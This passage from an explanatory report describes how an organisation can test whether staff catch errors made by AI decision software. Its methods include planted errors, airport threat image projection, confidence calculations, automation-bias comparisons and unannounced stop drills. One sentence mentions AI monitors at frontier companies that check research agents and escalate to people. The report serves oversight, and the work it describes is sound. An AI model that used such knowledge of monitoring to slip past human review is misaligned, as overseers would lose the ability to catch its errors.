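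That is sensible for a new casing or a larger display, but an AI model can change without any visible sign. Suppose an update lets the benefits software read pay slips from two employers but makes it worse at reading those of seasonal workers. The screen looks the same, but what the caseworkers learned about the software's weak points is now wrong, so they will check the wrong claims. Emergo by UL advises manufacturers to periodically reconsider whether new or modified outputs need more testing, and AESIA wants every new version to get special attention in training and its evaluation. The office already runs a set of old claims through each update to see which recommendations change. If the pattern of errors has shifted, the office should tell the caseworkers and give them a new prediction task based on the new version.

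People also forget things when nothing changes, particularly how to do what they rarely do, such as stopping the software. No evidence supports a particular interval between tests, so the office could start with a short test every six months and adjust that based on how much people forget. It should write new questions each time, because in a team of five everyone will soon know the old answers.

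## Testing whether users catch errors and intervene

A caseworker who knows what the software does, how to reverse a refusal and whom to call may still accept a wrong recommendation. To measure how often this happens, the office has to give her recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many she rejects. Few organisations do this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators who work from public sources, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar gap at the companies that develop the most advanced models, where AI monitors check research agents and pass suspicious cases to people. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of those people.

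### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted errors for more than twenty years. Bombs and guns hardly ever turn up in hand luggage, so a screener could work for years without learning whether she would spot one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger describe how it works in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The screener learns from a message whether she has found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm over a bag without one.

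At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose results fall below a minimum catch rate to take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined whether the projected images are good enough for this use. Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of the images, taken from 14 machines at a European airport.

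The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as a shoe heel, and others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected threats on average. Since unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. But screeners who do well on projected threats also do better on a certification test, so the figures are more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating the risk to passengers.

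Only 8% of images were unrealistic when the weapon appeared inside a bag, compared with 65% when it appeared among loose items in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues still advise airports to keep planting some threats among loose items, because screeners might otherwise stop looking there.

Despite this long experience, the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of the method's data as poorly researched. The US government's audit office, GAO, also found that some airports did not send complete results to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which limited the use of those results for training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

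The TSA also runs covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a forbidden item through the checkpoint. These test the whole screening process, including the machine and the bag search. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, the TSA found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, and in 2017 government inspectors found deficiencies in screeners' performance through their own covert tests.

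The benefits office could do something similar by sending a fictional claim through its public form. Such a test matters most where software filters what reviewers see. If a filter passes 80% of wrong recommendations to a caseworker and she catches 60% of those, the office catches only 48% overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring this end-to-end figure for this reason.

### Choosing and building the errors

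The office should begin with the errors that would do the most harm, including rare ones, and write down what it takes to catch each:

| Planted error | Possible harm | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The software reads €1,400 on a pay slip as €2,400 and recommends refusal | The claimant can't pay her rent | Compare the pay slip with the extracted figure |
| It counts a son's wages as his father's, because they share a name | The father loses his benefit | Notice the date of birth |
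| It applies last year's income limit | The office refuses people who became entitled this year | Know the current rule |
| It leaves a child out of the household | The family receives too little | Notice that something is missing |
| It recommends approval although savings are over the limit | The claimant has to repay the money later | Open the bank statement |

The best test material is the software's own past mistakes, which the office knows from re-checks, appeals and incidents. The office can reuse a closed claim that the software got wrong, changing only the names and dates. Invented errors tend to be too neat. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set failed. Good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would have to notice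 that important information was missing. The missing child in the table is this kind of error.

Before using an error in the test, the office should show it to two experienced people, tell them that something is wrong, and give them the usual two minutes to find it. If neither can find it using the documents on the screen, the office's review can't catch this error, however careful the caseworker is. The office then needs another safeguard, such as an automatic comparison with the tax records.

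The test should also define in advance what counts as catching an error. In AESIA's example, a doctor who receives a wrong insulin dose from the system has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. A caseworker who rejects the software's refusal but copies its incorrect income figure into her own decision has caught only part of the error.

### Mixing planted errors into normal work

AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that works only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. Owners would use this mode before launch and as a training exercise. If a caseworker missed an error planted in a real claim, for example, they would refuse a real person. Baggage screening doesn't carry the same risk when a screener misses a projected gun, because the bag never contained one.

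That rule is right for a mode that changes the software's recommendations on live claims. But people in a test environment know they are being tested. The office can get closer to normal work by adding whole closed claims to the queue, so that no claimant depends on the answer. Airports can similarly use complete images of a bag and weapon, prepared and checked for flaws beforehand, but only where screeners don't see the bag itself. This limitation matters less for caseworkers because they seldom meet the claimant.

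Each planted claim needs a hidden code, and the system that sends letters and payments has to block every claim with that code. The office should test the block by having someone deliberately accept a batch of planted claims. Each evening, before the letters leave at six, someone who doesn't review claims should then check that none of the letters is for a planted claim. The telephone numbers in the planted files should lead to the tester, because a conscientious caseworker may ring the employer. An office that can't guarantee all this should follow AESIA and stay in the test environment.

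One planted error per caseworker per day would be a sensible average. A caseworker already sees about four wrong recommendations among 200 a day, so this raises the share from 2% to about 2.5%, too little to make her much more suspicious. The number on any one day should be random, because if she always got exactly one, she could relax as soon as she had found it. The office should also add an equal number of closed claims with correct recommendations, or caseworkers will learn that the recommendation is wrong whenever a claim looks old.

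At this rate the five caseworkers would handle 100 planted errors in a month of 20 working days. The ten added claims a day take about two minutes each, or 20 minutes of the team's 35 hours. For each planted error, the office records whether the caseworker caught it, how long she took and which documents she opened. It can also count false alarms in her real work, because a senior colleague rechecks every recommendation she rejects. A high catch rate means little if she spent six minutes on each planted claim or if her false alarms doubled in the same month.

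The tester should debrief the caseworker soon after her decision, as is done at airports, first asking what she looked at and then showing her the error. If she never opened the pay slip, she may need more time. If she opened it but misread the figures, the screen could show them side by side.

### How many planted errors are enough

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If the true catch rate is H, the chance of catching all n planted errors is Hⁿ. The lowest true rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

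H = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 errors this is 0.86. A team that catches all 20 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that its true catch rate is at least 86%. (This is a one-sided limit, because the office is worried only about a rate that is too low.)

| Planted errors, with no misses | True catch rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
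| 299 | 99% |

To show a catch rate of at least 95%, the team has to catch 59 errors without a miss. Even a very good team, with a true rate of 98%, has only a 30% chance of doing this. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer. The office can reach the same conclusion from 93 errors with one miss or from 124 with two, and the 98% team would pass the 124-error test 55% of the time.

It takes far fewer tests to show that a catch rate is poor. If the caseworkers catch 60 of the month's 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so 100 tests are enough to show that it is well below 95%.

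Results for one person are much less certain. A caseworker who catches 12 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend that airports pool data until they have enough to judge a screener, and use a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find.

All these calculations assume that the results are independent, which they aren't if the same person takes many of the tests. Suppose a provider tests one reviewer with 59 errors and she catches them all. She may be someone who always opens the pay slip, and 59 successes show that she does. They show very little about the next person. Statisticians allow for this by converting the number of tests into an effective number:

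effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. ρ is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. If ρ is 0.1, 100 tests of one reviewer are equivalent to about 9 independent tests. The same 100 tests are equivalent to about 34 independent tests if spread over five reviewers, and about 91 if spread over 50.

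This correction matters most to a provider that wants to make a claim about all its users. The benefits office can test all its caseworkers, so it mainly needs to give each the same number of errors. But the same reasoning also applies to the errors. Twenty versions of one misread pay slip test whether caseworkers compare incomes, but not whether they would notice that a child had been left out.

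### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the pass mark

A person can rely on a system too much or too little. At the rates assumed earlier, a normal day at the benefits office looks like this:

| | Caseworker follows the recommendation | Caseworker goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right (980) | Appropriate reliance: 931 | Under-reliance: 49 |
| Recommendation is wrong (20) | Over-reliance: 8 | Appropriate override: 12 |

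The over-reliance rate is the share of errors that the caseworkers miss, which is 8 in 20, or 40%. The under-reliance rate is the same as the false alarm rate, 49 in 980, or 5%. If an office reports only how often staff agree with the software (94%), readers can't see either rate.

The office cannot tell from either rate alone whether the review is good enough. It also needs a standard for comparison, and Schlicker and colleagues propose two. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would without AI.

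Comparing the team with the AI alone shows whether the review adds anything. The benefits office's review fails this test, because the team makes 57 wrong decisions a day and the software alone makes 20. Comparing the team with unaided caseworkers shows whether the office should have bought the software. The team passes this test if the caseworkers would make 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims by themselves.

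Schlicker and colleagues require only one of the two standards to be met, which is too lenient. In the last block of their heart-sound experiment, the system was always wrong, so participants easily met the first standard by being more accurate than it was, but they were still less accurate than people working without it. A team can also do better than unaided staff just because the software is good, even if the reviewers make its results slightly worse.

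An owner should therefore require both. This pass mark is demanding. It is close to what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that many teams would miss it. The owner should therefore plan for what to do if the office fails, rather than lower the mark until it passes.

To make the test fairer, the office should weight errors by the harm they do. At the rates above, the team would beat the software alone if a missed error were more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. Someone has to set the weights before the test, because they can decide the result. The office should also set a separate minimum catch rate for the most serious errors, such as wrongly ending a benefit, so that good results on trivial errors can't make up for missing serious ones.

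The unaided comparison also has to match what the office would really do without the software. Caseworkers with ten minutes per claim would probably make fewer mistakes than the team does in two, but the office couldn't handle 1,000 claims a day that way.

### The same claims with right, wrong and no advice

Planted errors show how many wrong recommendations people accept, but people would have made some of those mistakes without any software. To isolate automation bias, the office has to compare decisions on the same claims with and without the wrong advice.

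*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) shows why these tests need a comparison group that works without the AI. People looked for defects in video games, some with an AI's assessment and some without. In the cases that the AI misjudged, people who saw its assessment were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people who worked without it. Most of the errors therefore came from the difficulty of the cases, and the AI's advice accounted for about 12 percentage points. People who received background knowledge as well as the AI's assessment scored 27.4%.

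The benefits office could take 60 closed claims and prepare three versions of each, one with the right recommendation, one with a wrong recommendation and one with none. Every caseworker judges every claim once, a third of them in each version, and the office rotates the versions so that each claim appears in all three across the team. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Version | Correct decisions |
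|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 95% |
| No recommendation | 85% |
| Wrong recommendation | 60% |

Wrong advice lowers caseworkers' accuracy by 25 percentage points, which is the measure of automation bias, while right advice raises it by 10. Caseworkers are clearly biased, but if 98% of recommendations are right, the software would still help them, raising their rate of correct decisions from 85% to about 94%.

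It is better to add three of the 60 claims a day to the normal queue for four weeks, one in each version, than to give staff all of them in one morning. In a single batch, a third of the claims would have no recommendation and another third would have a wrong one, so staff would soon become suspicious. The claims without a recommendation need the same two-minute limit as the others. With five caseworkers, the office gets 100 decisions per version, which is enough to detect a difference of 25 percentage points but not one of 5. A provider with several customers could run the test with many more people.

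The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" under clause 5.5.2. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, and its free table of contents shows only the heading. The clauses before and after it begin on the same page, so it takes up less than a page, which is hardly enough to specify an experimental design, a sample size and a pass mark. An owner who waits for the final standard will probably still have to decide most of these things alone, or ask the provider which test it used and what the results were.

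### Drills for stopping and taking over

Planted errors test single decisions, but stopping the software takes several people, and the only way to learn whether they can do it is to have them do it. A stop test in which a technician just confirms that the button works is not much use.

The drill should come without warning. Only the person who runs it and one other, who can call it off, know the date. In the benefits office, they might add a dozen closed claims from the same large employer to the morning's queue, each with €1,000 too much income, and then record when each thing happens:

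| Time | Event | Minutes since the first wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | The first misread pay slip appears | 0 |
| 9.25 | A caseworker corrects one and reports it | 25 |
| 10.10 | The senior caseworker connects three reports and calls the team leader | 70 |
| 10.55 | The team leader decides to stop the software | 115 |
| 10.57 | She operates the switch | 117 |
| 11.10 | No further recommendation can take effect | 130 |
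| 12.30 | Caseworkers finish the first claims by hand | 210 |

The team leader spent 45 minutes trying to reach her manager before using the switch, although the procedure lets her stop the software without asking. Using the switch took only two minutes, so a better switch would barely shorten the delay. She would still have stopped the letters in time because they leave at six, but the same delay would be far too long for a system whose outputs take effect within the hour.

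Such a drill tests authority, which inspecting the software cannot do. It also tests willingness and coordination, which Gaube and colleagues also count among the preconditions for intervening. The office can make the drill harder by holding it while the team leader is on holiday, to see whether her deputy's login works. Someone playing the manager can also phone to ask whether the stop could wait until Friday.

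*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" as a related exercise for individual decisions. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. For example, a caseworker overrules a refusal planted as a test, and a message on the screen then states that the software's income figure has been confirmed, although the pay slip in front of her still shows €1,400. If she gives in, she can detect errors but can't be relied on to correct them under pressure. The ICO lists this exercise as optional.

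The drill continues after the software stops, because the office also has to reach the safe state and keep working, with caseworkers processing claims by hand for a while. With about 143 claims arriving an hour and 30 leaving, about 225 would be waiting after two hours. Once the software is back, the team needs an hour and a half to clear them. The office can manage that once or twice a year on a quiet day. Someone should also check the restart, in case the software sends letters twice or loses queued claims.

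If stopping a system could hurt someone, as with an insulin pump, people have to practise on a simulator or a spare device. To test oversight of an AI agent, an office can use a copy of its database. The tester stops the agent halfway through merging duplicate claims, and the caseworker has to identify which records the agent has already changed and restore them.

### Objections to planted errors

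People behave differently when they know that someone is watching, which is a serious problem for a single announced test because staff may check more carefully than usual while it lasts. It is much less of a problem if planted errors are a permanent part of the work, as they are at airports, because the extra attention then becomes permanent too. But an office that measures a catch rate of 80% with planted errors in the queue can't assume that the rate will stay at 80% after it removes them.

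A planted error can also be too obvious. The office can check this by mixing 20 planted errors with 20 real ones and asking experienced colleagues to identify which are which. Someone who guesses gets 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the planted ones look artificial. The office can also compare the catch rate for planted errors with re-checks from normal monitoring. If caseworkers catch 85% of planted errors but re-checks suggest that they catch only 60% of real ones, the planted errors are too easy, and the office should rely on the lower figure.

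The test takes little staff time, but building the errors takes longer. At half an hour each, 100 different errors would take 50 hours to build. Showing the same 20 errors once to each of five caseworkers would still give 100 results and take only 10 hours of building, provided that colleagues don't warn one another.

Planted errors can damage trust because they are a form of deception. A caseworker who suspects that her manager is setting traps may start rejecting recommendations to be safe. The office should tell everyone in advance that it uses planted errors and why, without saying when, and should handle each person's results as carefully as it handles the logs. Airports use such results to take individuals off the job, but 20 planted errors per person a month are too few to justify that decision.

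The hardest objection is that some tasks have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which can't all be satisfied at once, so a tester can't just plant "an unfair decision". The office can instead plant breaches of a rule it has already adopted. If its policy is that a claimant's first name must not matter, it can give a caseworker two claims that differ only in the claimant's first name and the recommendation, and see whether she objects.

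Many unfair patterns can't be seen in single cases, so the person to test for these is the one who reads the monthly figures. The office could give the senior caseworker a copy of the dashboard in which the error rate for self-employed people has risen to 12% and see whether she notices.

Open-ended text raises a similar difficulty. If an AI system drafts a report on a claimant's circumstances, the tester can plant a false statement or delete an important fact, and count a catch only if the reviewer names that flaw. False alarms are harder to count because a reviewer's other objections may be justified. The peer-review benchmark with 100 planted errors doesn't measure false alarms. An office could have two experts separately judge a sample of the objections and count only those on which they agree. This leaves out borderline cases, where judgment matters most, so a good score shows only that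 reviewers catch clear mistakes.

### After a failed test

A failed test is evidence that real errors have been getting through, so the office should protect claimants without waiting to find the cause. It can restrict the software to recommending approvals, send every refusal to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the recommendation, or give caseworkers more time for the claims where they did worst. The ICO suggests that organisations prepare a fallback, such as a partly or fully manual process, and agree how long to use it while developers repair the system. It also expects them to write target accuracy rates and tolerances into the test plan and to report the results to senior management.

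If caseworkers missed most of the planted claims in which the software left out a child, the office should then search recent decisions for households whose application lists more children than the software counted.

The pattern of missed errors usually points to the cause. If one caseworker misses many errors over several months, she may need training or a different task. If all five caseworkers miss the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the workload or the instructions. If they notice errors but let them pass, the office should ask what happened the last time somebody overrode the software.

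After the repair, the office needs to test with new errors, because everyone has seen the old ones. It also has to avoid repeating the test until the team passes. A team whose true catch rate is just under 95% has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 errors on any one attempt, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The office should report every attempt, including failures.

Some reviews will fail again even after a serious attempt to fix them. The errors may be too rare or too well hidden for anyone to catch, or may happen too fast. The office then has to stop relying on caseworkers to catch that kind of error, and either find a technical safeguard that does or stop using the software to make the decision.
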